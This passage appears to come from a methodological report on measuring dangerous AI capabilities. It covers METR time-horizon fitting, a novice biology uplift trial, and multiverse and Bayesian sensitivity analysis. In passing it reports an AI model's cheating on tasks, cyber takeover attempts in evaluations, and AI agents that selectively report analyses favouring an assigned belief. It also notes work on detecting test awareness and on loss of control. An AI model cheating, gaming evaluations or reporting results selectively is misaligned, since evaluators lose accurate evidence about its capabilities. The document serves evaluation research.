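Counting completions also hides how far the failed attempts got. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps when the institute first tested it, while Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished, averaged 16. Three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts completed all 32 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. Its failed attempts therefore got only about two steps further than Opus 4.6's, on average, and most of its lead came from the three completed attacks. An average of 22 could also come from ten attempts that all stopped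 at step 22, with no takeover. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by publishing the number of steps reached in each attempt.

Extra tries help less when an AI model keeps failing the same tasks. METR gives an example from GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, one try solves half of the tasks overall. Five tries solve nearly all the mixed tasks but none of those it always fails, so the total rises only to about 66%. If every task had a 50% chance of success instead, five tries would solve 97%. An evaluator therefore needs to calculate the chance of at least one success for each task separately and then average the results.

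### A laboratory trial with several answers

Many harmful projects have several stages, and an evaluator can ask whether AI helps people finish the whole project or how much it helps with each stage. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports different answers to these two questions from the same trial.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. Growing cells,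 assembling DNA and producing virus formed the core sequence.

Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as the main endpoint. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, and the difference was not statistically significant. After the trial, they also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks. The table gives the success rate in the AI group divided by the rate in the internet group, so a ratio of 1 means no effect.

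| Summary | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main endpoint) | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Measuring small volumes | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing virus | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
| Core sequence, estimated from pooled data | 1.32 | 0.69–2.35 |
| A typical task, estimated from pooled data | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |

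The main endpoint is closer to the threat, because an attacker has to complete every stage. But only nine people reached it, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AI didn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

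The pooled analysis estimates how much AI helps with a typical task of this kind. It assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, so each task's results influence the estimates for the others. It also accounts for differences in participants' skill. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the estimated probability of a positive effect on a typical task is 85.5%. The results on the other tasks also raise the estimate for the core sequence from 0.79 to 1.32, although the underlying data are the same.

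The pooled estimate also has weaknesses. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, because so few people had completed the tasks. They tried four versions of the statistical model, which gave similar pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks. They conclude that an effect larger than about 2.6 times is unlikely on a typical task, but the separate results are compatible with an increase of more than three times for producing virus and more than four times for measuring RNA.

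The result also depends on which participants the researchers count. The difference between the groups in growing cells just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance when they counted everyone (p = 0.059), but met it when they counted only the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (p = 0.025). The first analysis shows the effect of offering people AI, and the second is closer to the effect on people who persist. An attacker would presumably persist, but excluding people who left could bias the comparison if the AI influenced who stayed.

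Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so the comparisons largely repeat each other. The result also depends on the cut-off for progress. At the halfway milestone for virus production, which the researchers had chosen in advance, the two groups were almost level, at 13.0% with AI and 13.2% without.

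A developer could accurately report either that AI did not increase the number of novices who finished or that it probably helped them make more progress. The trial does not show that AI meets a threshold of meaningful help to novices, but it also does not rule out that AI doubles their success rate. The AI models tested are now more than a year old, and the researchers warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

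### How METR calculates a time horizon

A time horizon combines results from tasks of very different lengths. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks. For each AI model, METR assumes that the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

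Here h is the 50% time horizon, because σ(0) is one half and the expression inside σ is zero when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that maximise

Σ w[S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

where S is the AI model's observed success rate on a task and w is the task's weight. The sum is highest when the predicted success rates are close to the observed ones.

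Each task has a weight of 1/√(family size), which prevents a large family of similar tasks from dominating the result. In a family of 16 tasks, each task has a weight of 1/4, so the family has a total weight of 4. That total would be 16 if every task counted equally, and 1 if every family counted equally.

METR calculates the uncertainty with a bootstrap, the same kind of random resampling that the AI Security Institute uses for its error bands. It draws task families at random, so some appear several times and others not at all, then does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task. For each resample, it recalculates the weights and refits the curve. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval.

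The same two numbers, h and β, determine every other time horizon. The predicted success rate is p at a task length of h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% time horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, h is 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. Its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, which follows from METR's description of a corrected estimate of 1 hour 16 minutes as a 9% increase. Dividing 70 by 719 gives 0.097, so

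β = log(1/4) / log(0.097) ≈ 0.6

The fitted curve is shallow. Doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by only about 1.5. The curve predicts 98% success on a one-minute task and 37% on a 30-hour task, which is longer than any in the suite.

The 80% horizon is therefore not a separate measurement. One of the main researchers behind the original time-horizon work explains in a later note for METR that a success curve with only two parameters cannot fit its top and bottom independently. If a model improves on hard tasks it usually fails, its curve can become shallower and its 80% horizon can fall.

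### Why failing easy tasks can raise the horizon

Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that take a person only a few minutes. METR tested how much this matters by changing all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

This happens because the fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out to be wrong. The altered results produce a slope of nearly 1, and a curve that steep predicts more than 99.5% success on a one-minute task. A single failure then adds a penalty of about 6, compared with 3.9 under the real curve, which predicts 98% success. It would take more than 100 successes to offset the difference, so a few failures on easy tasks are enough to make the fitted curve shallower.

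A shallower curve predicts less success on short tasks and more on long ones. The two curves for Opus 4.6 cross at a task length between five and six hours, where both predict just over 60% success. Beyond that point, the shallower curve stays higher and reaches 50% at a longer task length. Results from much longer tasks would correct the curve if it were too high, but the suite has few tasks of that length.

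METR found a large fall in the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, which was closest to the limit of the suite. But the test shows that a higher 50% horizon doesn't always mean better performance. Evaluators can check for this by looking at success rates for each range of task lengths as well as the fitted horizon.

### METR's sensitivity study

METR published these tests in March 2026 in a study of how its analysis choices affect time horizons. The study followed the discovery of a mistake in METR's software, which until 3 March had penalised steep slopes and so made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting this reduced the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons.

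METR then examined choices that other analysts could reasonably have made differently. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes METR reports.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's usual method | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Same slope for every AI model | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Weibull curve, borrowed from survival analysis | about 11 h 10 min | about 1 h 10 min |
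| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

METR tried about ten alternatives to its usual curve, including some that allow for occasional failures on very easy tasks and some that assume no particular shape. For recent AI models, these lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR also tested how well each method predicted the results for each family of tasks when that family was left out of the fitting. The method that gives every AI model the same slope predicted best. Its 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 is about 30% shorter than the published one, which is a good reason to suspect the published figure is too high.

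About 15% of the tasks are public, so their solutions could have entered models' training data. Removing them changed most 50% horizons by no more than 10%, but lowered Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that drop came from the five RE-Bench tasks, which cover machine-learning research. On one of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so METR considers the results legitimate. The drop therefore seems to reflect the influence of a few long tasks more than contamination of the training data.

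METR's task lengths are noisy because people vary in how long they take to complete a task, and for some tasks METR has only an estimate. METR calculates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the true task length, and that 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest. If a task listed at 16 hours really takes 8, a success on it makes the AI model look more capable than it is.

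METR can't remove this noise, so it added more to measure the effect. Adding as much noise again made Opus 4.6's 50% horizon about 1.6 times as long on average. METR assumes that removing the existing noise would shorten the horizon by the same factor, which gives 7 hours 38 minutes. This correction is rough. In individual simulations, the added noise lengthened the horizon by between 0% and 150%, and METR cannot rule out a true correction anywhere from 0% to 60%. The correction brings the different curves closer together. With all tasks included, the four that gave a usable result put the 50% horizon between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

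METR also treated every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task. This shortened recent AI models' 50% horizons by 10–15% and affected their 80% horizons less. Some 50% horizons stayed above 8 hours, so a few tasks with badly overestimated lengths cannot be the only reason for the high horizon estimates.

Giving every task the same weight, regardless of the size of its family, changed the horizons by less than 10%. Leaving out a set of very short tasks had a similarly small effect.

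Most of these alternatives shorten the 50% horizon, but this depends partly on which alternatives METR chose to test. METR's earlier note describes choices about human times that would lengthen the horizon. When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For times of 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. According to METR, using ordinary averages would make average task times about 25% longer. METR also leaves out people who fail a task, often for reasons unrelated to its difficulty. Treating someone who gives up after six hours as evidence that the task takes longer than that would lengthen task times further, but hiring faster experts would shorten them.

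The longest 50% horizon in the table is 2.2 times the shortest. This difference is large, but smaller than the 24-fold range that came from scoring GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in different ways, or the sevenfold increase in cyber horizons when the token budget grew from 2.5 million to 50 million.

### Which tasks to include

METR concludes that reasonable alternative analyses generally give estimates within its published intervals. It says the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of analysis, and often makes the estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

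METR's changes to its own task suite provide direct evidence that task choice matters. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, increasing the total from 170 to 228. METR also switched to different testing software, but found that this had relatively little effect. The table shows some of the new 50% horizons, which METR calculated before the March correction.

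| AI model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as this version of GPT-4's on the old suite, and 59 times as long on the new one. Progress also appeared faster, with the estimated doubling time since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131. METR points out that 131 days is within the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but also that this interval covers the estimates that an entirely new set of tasks might produce. About two-thirds of the tasks in the new suite came from the old one, so a shift almost to the edge of the interval is more notable than it would be if all the tasks were new.

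The bootstrap cannot fully measure the uncertainty from task choice, because it only resamples tasks that METR already has. If the suite contains no task that requires working with other people, none of the resampled versions will contain one either. METR found that time horizons for using a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, far outside any interval in the software results. A developer who uses a software horizon to judge the risk of automated AI research has to argue separately that the tasks resemble that research, because the interval is not evidence that they do.

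Long tasks are the hardest to choose well because they are expensive to create and time. The new suite has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five of them. Mythos Preview solved all six cyber tasks of that length in the AI Security Institute's suite in every attempt, even with the small token budget. Those results show that its time horizon is long, but the horizon's length can't be estimated from them without any failures.

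### Are the intervals wide enough, or too wide?

An alternative estimate can change a decision even when it falls inside a wide published interval. With private tasks and the noise correction, the estimate for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours 20 minutes, just inside the published interval of 5 to 66 hours. That estimate has its own sampling error, and its interval would probably extend well below 5 hours. Comparing each alternative estimate with the original interval therefore understates the total uncertainty.

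*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, an outside critique, argues that the intervals are too wide to be useful because the tests fail to distinguish AI models with obvious differences in ability. It gives the example of GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, whose intervals overlap substantially. It accepts that the trend is visible over several years, but says it is not visible over shorter periods.

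The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because both AI models attempted the same tasks. If a resampled suite contains harder tasks, both horizons fall, so the difference between them varies less than either horizon does. METR makes this point about relative comparisons, and it has the data to publish an interval for the ratio between two horizons. METR still considers it meaningless to ask whether a new AI model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. Changes in the suite can also affect AI models differently. Removing the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% but most others by much less.

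In reply to another critique, *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the original authors explained that METR had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. This was reasonable for the original purpose of estimating a trend over many years. METR's note explains that it hardly matters for that purpose whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 or 3 seconds. The estimated doubling time since 2019 was 196 days with both the old and new suites, although both estimates used the same old results for the earliest AI models.

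Comparing one AI model with a capability threshold requires more precision than tracking a trend. At a doubling time of 131 days, the difference between 12 hours and 5 hours 20 minutes is about five months of progress, which is small on a chart that covers seven years. But if a developer had set a threshold at a 50% horizon of 8 hours, Opus 4.6 would exceed it under METR's usual method and fall below it when only private tasks were used. If the threshold were an 80% horizon of 8 hours, the model would fall well below it under every method METR tried.

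## How can the sensitivity of a result be measured?

METR's alternative analyses changed the estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by several hours without any new attempts. Testing a different scaffold or a larger token budget requires new attempts, and an evaluator may also want to test several changes together. The methods for measuring sensitivity differ in the resources they require and the effects they can miss.

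An invented example makes them easier to compare. Suppose an evaluator tests one AI model on a set of hacking tasks, and the developer's policy sets the capability threshold at a 40% success rate. The evaluator has two scaffolds (A and B), two token budgets and two scoring rules, and considers every option defensible. For simplicity, the table gives the true success rate, with no sampling error, for each of the eight specifications.

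| Scaffold and budget | Strict scoring | Lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|
| A, low budget | 20% | 24% |
| A, high budget | 32% | 44% |
| B, low budget | 28% | 32% |
| B, high budget | 48% | 68% |

### Changing one choice at a time

The simplest method changes one choice from a baseline while holding the others fixed. With scaffold A, the low budget and strict scoring as the baseline, the success rate is 20%. Switching to scaffold B gives 28%, raising the budget gives 32%, and relaxing the scoring rule gives 24%. All four rates are well below the 40% threshold, but three of the eight possible combinations of choices exceed it, and one reaches 68%. An evaluator who used only this method might miss those combinations and report that the conclusion is robust.

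The method misses them because the effect of each choice depends on the others. Separately, the three changes add 8, 12 and 4 points, which would give a rate of 44% if their effects simply added up. The actual rate with all three is 24 points higher. A better scaffold might help an AI model use tokens that it would waste with a basic scaffold, and a lenient scoring rule makes more difference when more attempts come close to success.

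Interactions can also make a combined effect smaller than the separate effects imply. Two of METR's changes cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40% and 36% when METR applied them separately. If their effects multiplied, the horizon would fall to about 4 hours 35 minutes, but METR's combined analysis gave 5 hours 20 minutes.

The result also depends on the baseline. An evaluator who started from scaffold B with the high budget and lenient scoring, then changed one choice at a time, would get 44%, 48% and 32%, and would see that the budget alone can move the AI model across the threshold.

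With ten choices of two options each, changing one choice at a time requires only 11 specifications, while testing every combination requires 1,024. If any single change moves the result across the threshold, the conclusion is sensitive to that choice. If none does, a combination of changes might still do so.

### Testing every combination

A full grid covers every combination, so it shows any interaction between the listed choices as well as the average effect of each one. In the example, the average success rate is 48% with the high budget and 26% with the low one, a difference of 22 points. The scaffold makes an average difference of 14 points and the scoring rule 10. These averages are larger than the 12, 8 and 4 points found by changing one choice at a time from the baseline, because each choice happened to have its smallest effect there.

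The size of the grid is the product of the numbers of options. Three scaffolds, three prompts, three budgets, two scoring rules and two aggregation methods make 108 specifications, but only the nine pairs of scaffold and prompt need their own attempts. Evaluators can rescore and recombine those attempts to cover the other choices. They can also read the results for smaller budgets from a success curve, provided the AI model would behave the same way under a smaller limit. With 107 tasks, five attempts at each and about $10 per attempt, as in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, the whole grid would cost roughly $48,000.

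If the full grid is too much to test, the evaluator can test a balanced half, in which each option appears equally often with each option of every other choice. In the example, one half contains the rates 24%, 32%, 28% and 68%, and the other contains 20%, 44%, 32% and 48%. Each half needs four specifications, the same number as the single changes, but at least one has a rate above the threshold. But half a grid can't separate the effect of a choice from some of the interactions. The estimated effect of the scaffold would be 20 points from the first half and 8 from the second, while the true effect is 14.

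Real grids also contain sampling error. If each rate in the example came from 25 separate attempts, chance alone would produce, on average, about twice as much apparent interaction as the table contains. An evaluator would need hundreds of attempts per specification to measure interactions of this size well, but far fewer to detect the difference between 20% and 68%.

### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

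In social science too, researchers with the same data can reach different conclusions by making different reasonable choices. One response to this problem is multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues introduced in 2016. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four steps: list the decisions that could vary, find legitimate alternatives for each, remove invalid combinations, and run the analysis with each one that remains.

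One way to display the results is a specification curve, which sorts them from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one underneath. In the invented example, the curve would run 20, 24, 28, 32, 32, 44, 48, 68. The three results above the 40% threshold would be the ones that combine the high budget with scaffold B, lenient scoring or both. Knowing this is more useful than knowing only how many results exceed the threshold, because a developer can ask whether a likely attacker would have the high budget and a scaffold as good as B.

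A 2014 study claimed that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Simonsohn and colleagues analysed the data in 1,728 ways and found that the result depended on decisions such as whether to remove outliers. Linde and colleagues got more consistent results when they reanalysed a study which had found that news outlets cover China more if their country trades more with it. All 144 of their specifications gave a positive relationship, although some of the intervals included zero.

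The curve becomes hard to read as the number of specifications grows. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, argue that readers can barely match results to choices when there are 144 specifications, and that doing so is nearly impossible with 1,728. Simonsohn's team published a plot of only 250 specifications. The main alternative, a density plot, shows how often each result occurs but omits the choices. *IPMAN* proposes a decision tree that keeps only the most influential choices. It also warns against a common summary that gives each choice one fixed effect, because it doesn't show interactions between choices.

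A multiverse analysis can also reveal specifications that do not work. Researchers usually leave these out, but *Making Uncertainty Visible* recommends reporting them. In an AI evaluation, they would include scaffolds that cannot read the model's commands, a fault that could otherwise be mistaken for low capability.

None of the dangerous-capability evaluations discussed so far came with a full specification curve covering elicitation, scoring and aggregation. METR's sensitivity study comes closest, but it reanalysed existing attempts and mostly changed one choice at a time.

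### Who decides which specifications are reasonable?

A multiverse analysis covers only the specifications that analysts choose to include. One requirement is that they all measure the same thing. Otherwise, as Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026) point out in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, the results may differ because the question has changed. For instance, a strict scoring rule might count only attacks that follow the intended route, while a lenient one also counts shortcuts. If the threat is that an attacker gets in by any route, the strict rule measures something else and does not belong in the analysis.

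The same test applies to prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) counts different wordings as variants of one prompt only if the task, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring stay the same. Telling an AI model that a program contains a vulnerability, as Google's Project Zero did in one test, would probably fail this requirement, because the model no longer has to discover that there is one.

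A list of specifications can be too long if it includes unjustified ones. *IPMAN* recounts a dispute over a 2025 study by Ganslmeier and Vlandas, who ran 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that findings in political science are not robust. Auspurg replied that many of these specifications violated basic statistical assumptions, and that the results became more stable without most of the unjustified ones. A developer could similarly make an alarming result look doubtful by adding many weak scaffolds and tiny budgets that no serious attacker would use.

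The list of decisions can also be too short. Linde and colleagues suggest concentrating on the most important decisions when the analysis requires a lot of computation, but admit that choosing them gives researchers another way to influence the result. They therefore recommend registering the list in advance.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested how an analyst's beliefs affect which specifications the analyst chooses. They gave AI agents real datasets and questions on which researchers disagree, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Some agents received a short statement of belief on one side, and others received one on the opposite side. All received the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none was told to seek a particular result. Each agent tried ten analyses in each of ten rounds and then chose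 one to report.

On immigration, the two groups of agents reported opposing results, and the gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real relationship, the gap between the agents was still about 40% as large as with the real data.

The agents' logs show that the two groups got nearly the same results in the first round, and that the gap widened as they explored different analyses. Pro-immigration agents, for example, more often measured immigration by the number of new arrivals, which tended to give positive results, and less often by the number of immigrants already in the country. At the end, the agents tended to report an analysis that suited their assigned belief.

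Expert review would have missed most of this. In 78% of a sample of 40 reports, at least two of three reviewers with PhD-level statistical training found no major error. The reviewers' agreement about which reports were acceptable averaged only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A rule that admits every specification an expert considers reasonable would therefore produce different lists for different experts.

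The study did not involve capability evaluations, and the agents may have followed their assigned beliefs more closely than a professional evaluator would. But evaluators also try different specifications and choose among them. An evaluator who expects an AI model to be safe may stop improving the scaffold as soon as the score looks plausible, sooner than one who expects danger. A sensible precaution is to ask people with each expectation to propose specifications before anyone sees the results, and to log every specification the evaluators try.

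### Why the share above a threshold is not a probability

Three of the eight invented specifications, or 37.5%, exceed the threshold. This share depends on which options the evaluator happened to list, so it is not the probability that the AI model has reached the threshold. It can change even when the AI model and the evaluator's knowledge of it stay the same. For example, including an even lower budget would add four more results below 40%, and the share would fall to 3 in 12, or 25%. Including a third scaffold nearly identical to B would instead raise the share to 5 in 12, or 42%.

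*IPMAN* calls this mistake the "illusion of probability". The most common result in a multiverse is no more likely to be correct than any other. Saraceno and Calcagnì likewise say they do not treat specifications as a random sample of possible analyses, or their frequencies as probabilities. The 37% average in the example has the same weakness, since it weights eight specifications equally when they may not be equally relevant.

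The share becomes a probability only when someone states how likely each specification is. Miao and colleagues do this with the "m-value", which measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that researchers might have chosen. For a reported result t,

m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t), P(T ≥ t)}

where T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a declared distribution. For the immigration question, the distribution consisted of 4,392 analyses by AI agents with positive, negative or neutral views, all of which had passed an automated review. The middle 95% of the agents' estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis.

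A small m-value suggests that someone may have selected an extreme result, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong. The m-value also depends on how Miao and colleagues instructed the agents, but 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 cut-off when they rebuilt the distribution with a different AI model and scaffold. However, about a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents had not tried. The method also needs many specifications. With eight equally weighted results, m can't fall below 0.25, so the method could not flag even an evaluator who had deliberately reported the lowest result.

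### Dividing up the variance

A grid can also show how much each choice contributes to the spread of the results. In the example, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean of 37%) is 215 squared percentage points. A choice with two options contributes the square of half its average effect. The budget contributes 11², or 121, about 56% of the total. The scaffold contributes 7², or 49 (23%), and the scoring rule contributes 5², or 25 (12%). Interactions between the choices contribute the remaining 20 (9%).

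These shares depend on the options tested for each choice as well as on the choices themselves. If the two budgets had been closer together, so that the budget's effect was 11 points instead of 22, and nothing else had changed, the budget's share would have fallen from 56% to 24%. The scaffold would then have had the largest share, at 39%. The finding that the budget matters most therefore applies only to the budgets and scaffolds in the grid.

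Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational testing in 1972, extends this approach to several test-takers. It asks how reliably a test would tell them apart if the testers had used other questions, graders or conditions. For AI models that all attempt the same tasks with the same prompts, the coefficient is

G = σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(MP)/p + σ²(MI)/i + σ²(MPI)/(pi)]

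Here σ²(M) is the variance between the AI models' underlying average scores. The term σ²(MP) measures how differently the AI models respond to particular prompts, σ²(MI) does the same for tasks, and σ²(MPI) covers the remaining error. There are p prompts and i tasks. G is 1 if a different set of prompts and tasks would give the same comparison and 0 if the comparison is all noise.

The formula shows which kind of extra data would help. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, applied the theory to a method for detecting whether an AI model recognises that it is being tested. The method compares the model's internal activity on prompts that announce a test with its activity on ordinary prompts. Noël tried 36 pairs of prompt wordings on four small AI models. Differences between the AI models explained only 0.8% of the variance in the scores, and G was 0.018 for a single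 pair of wordings. Unlimited test items would raise G only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to about 0.54.

According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), disagreement between AI graders adds error that more test items cannot reduce. An evaluator with one AI grader and 1,000 tasks may therefore learn more by adding a second grader than by adding another 1,000 tasks.

Like a ranking, G does not change when every score rises by the same amount, even if the rise moves every AI model across the threshold. Generalizability theory has a second coefficient that accounts for such shifts, and evaluators should use it when comparing scores with a threshold. In Noël's study, this second coefficient was 0.014.

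The other limitation is that both coefficients require a range of AI models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated G at 0.25 from five AI models, four scaffolds and four safety benchmarks, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88, almost the whole scale. The study projects that eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise G to 0.51, but this is also very uncertain because it relies on the same five AI models. G may also be low because the AI models have similar abilities, even if the test measures each of them well.

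### Hierarchical Bayesian models

Real evaluation data are often too uneven for a simple grid. Some tasks have ten attempts and others two, and some combinations of scaffold and budget are missing. Hierarchical statistical models can handle such data by estimating all the effects together. For the invented example, an evaluator could write the chance of success p on a task as

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + scaffold + budget + scoring rule + task

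The left side is the log-odds of success, which keeps p between 0 and 1. The statistical model is hierarchical because it treats the task effects as draws from a common distribution. If a task has only two attempts, its estimate moves towards the average for similar tasks, which reduces the influence of luck. A Bayesian version starts with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before the evaluator sees the data, and then updates it with the data.

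The UK's AI Security Institute has published a framework and software for this, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which can separate variation between AI models, tasks, prompts and scaffolds. The paper gives the example of a 25% threshold on a benchmark. Few people would consider an AI model harmless at 24.9% and risky at 25.1%, but a single score without any uncertainty gives no other basis for deciding. A Bayesian analysis can estimate the probability that the success rate exceeds the threshold. Unlike the share of specifications above the threshold, this is a probability, but it is valid only if the statistical model and the prior are reasonable.

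In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an estimated success rate of 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. An average over all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them tested reasoning. HiBayES estimates overall performance at roughly two-thirds, midway between the two domains. The 78% figure is right for a user whose questions have the same mix as the benchmark, although Luettgau and colleagues describe it as an overestimate. The two overall figures differ mainly in how much weight they give each domain, and the evaluator has to make that aggregation choice because no statistical method can.

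Another demonstration is closer to measuring specification sensitivity. The AI Security Institute ran four AI models on tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with different amounts of reasoning and ten attempts per task. *HiBayES*, the institute's summary of the work, reports that more reasoning improved some AI models' performance. The AI models solved many tasks either every time or never, so the institute used a statistical model that allows for such extremes. This model fitted the data better than the standard one.

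In their framework, Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two AI models perform equally well if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule could mislead evaluators. Suppose one AI model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and another in 450 of 1,000. Their intervals are about 11% to 60% and 42% to 48%, so an evaluator applying the rule would conclude that they perform equally well. But the first interval is wide only because the model made so few attempts, and the true difference could be large. To show that two AI models or two scaffolds are equivalent, an evaluator should estimate the difference between them and check that all its plausible values are small.

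The choice of prior can also affect the result. Luettgau and colleagues accept this, but reply that a prior is at least explicit, so other researchers can criticise it. The prior matters most when the data cover few options. An evaluator learns very little from two scaffolds about how much scaffolds vary in general, so an estimate for a third would depend heavily on the prior. The evaluator can repeat the analysis with several priors to see how much the result changes.

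Such data can be sparse. *Agent Psychometrics* (2026) separated the contributions of AI models and scaffolds to results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The estimated abilities of the AI models had a correlation of 0.97 with those from a single common scaffold. However, the average AI model had been run in only about three scaffolds, including the common one. The paper acknowledges that this may explain part of the correlation.

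The scale also affects what counts as an interaction. In the invented example, interactions account for about 7% of the variance on the log-odds scale and 9% on the percentage-point scale. Adding the three single changes in log-odds predicts a 48% success rate for the most generous specification. This is closer to the true 68% than the earlier prediction of 44%, but still far too low. An evaluator who leaves interactions out of the formula could therefore underestimate the danger even with a good statistical method.

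The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends similar statistical models but doesn't insist on Bayesian methods. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates them on results from 22 AI models. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval because the test contains only a sample of that population.

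The same distinction is useful for specifications. An evaluator may want to know how an AI model performs with scaffolds A and B, or how it would perform with the range of scaffolds that attackers might build. The second question is usually the important one for safety but much harder to answer, because evaluators don't choose scaffolds at random from those that attackers will use.

NIST also separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. A group of AI models averaged about 83% on both word problems and logic problems, but their performance on the word problems varied more between questions and less between attempts at the same question. If a model's performance on a dangerous task varies between attempts, an attacker may succeed by trying again.

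### Rescoring evidence as a strict or generous rater would

Some conclusions about dangerous capabilities rest on expert ratings of evidence rather than on success rates. Reviewers can test how sensitive these conclusions are by asking what a stricter or more generous rater would have concluded. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) does this in a review of 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025. The studies cover eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system.

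Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured the intended property, covered all of it, and would generalise beyond the experiment. They chose between "reasonable", "caution" and "insufficient", and the majority decided. A study with any "insufficient" rating counted as speculative. Otherwise, the reviewers classed its finding as weak if most ratings were "caution" and strong if most were "reasonable". They then combined the studies of each property. Their labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely the risk is.

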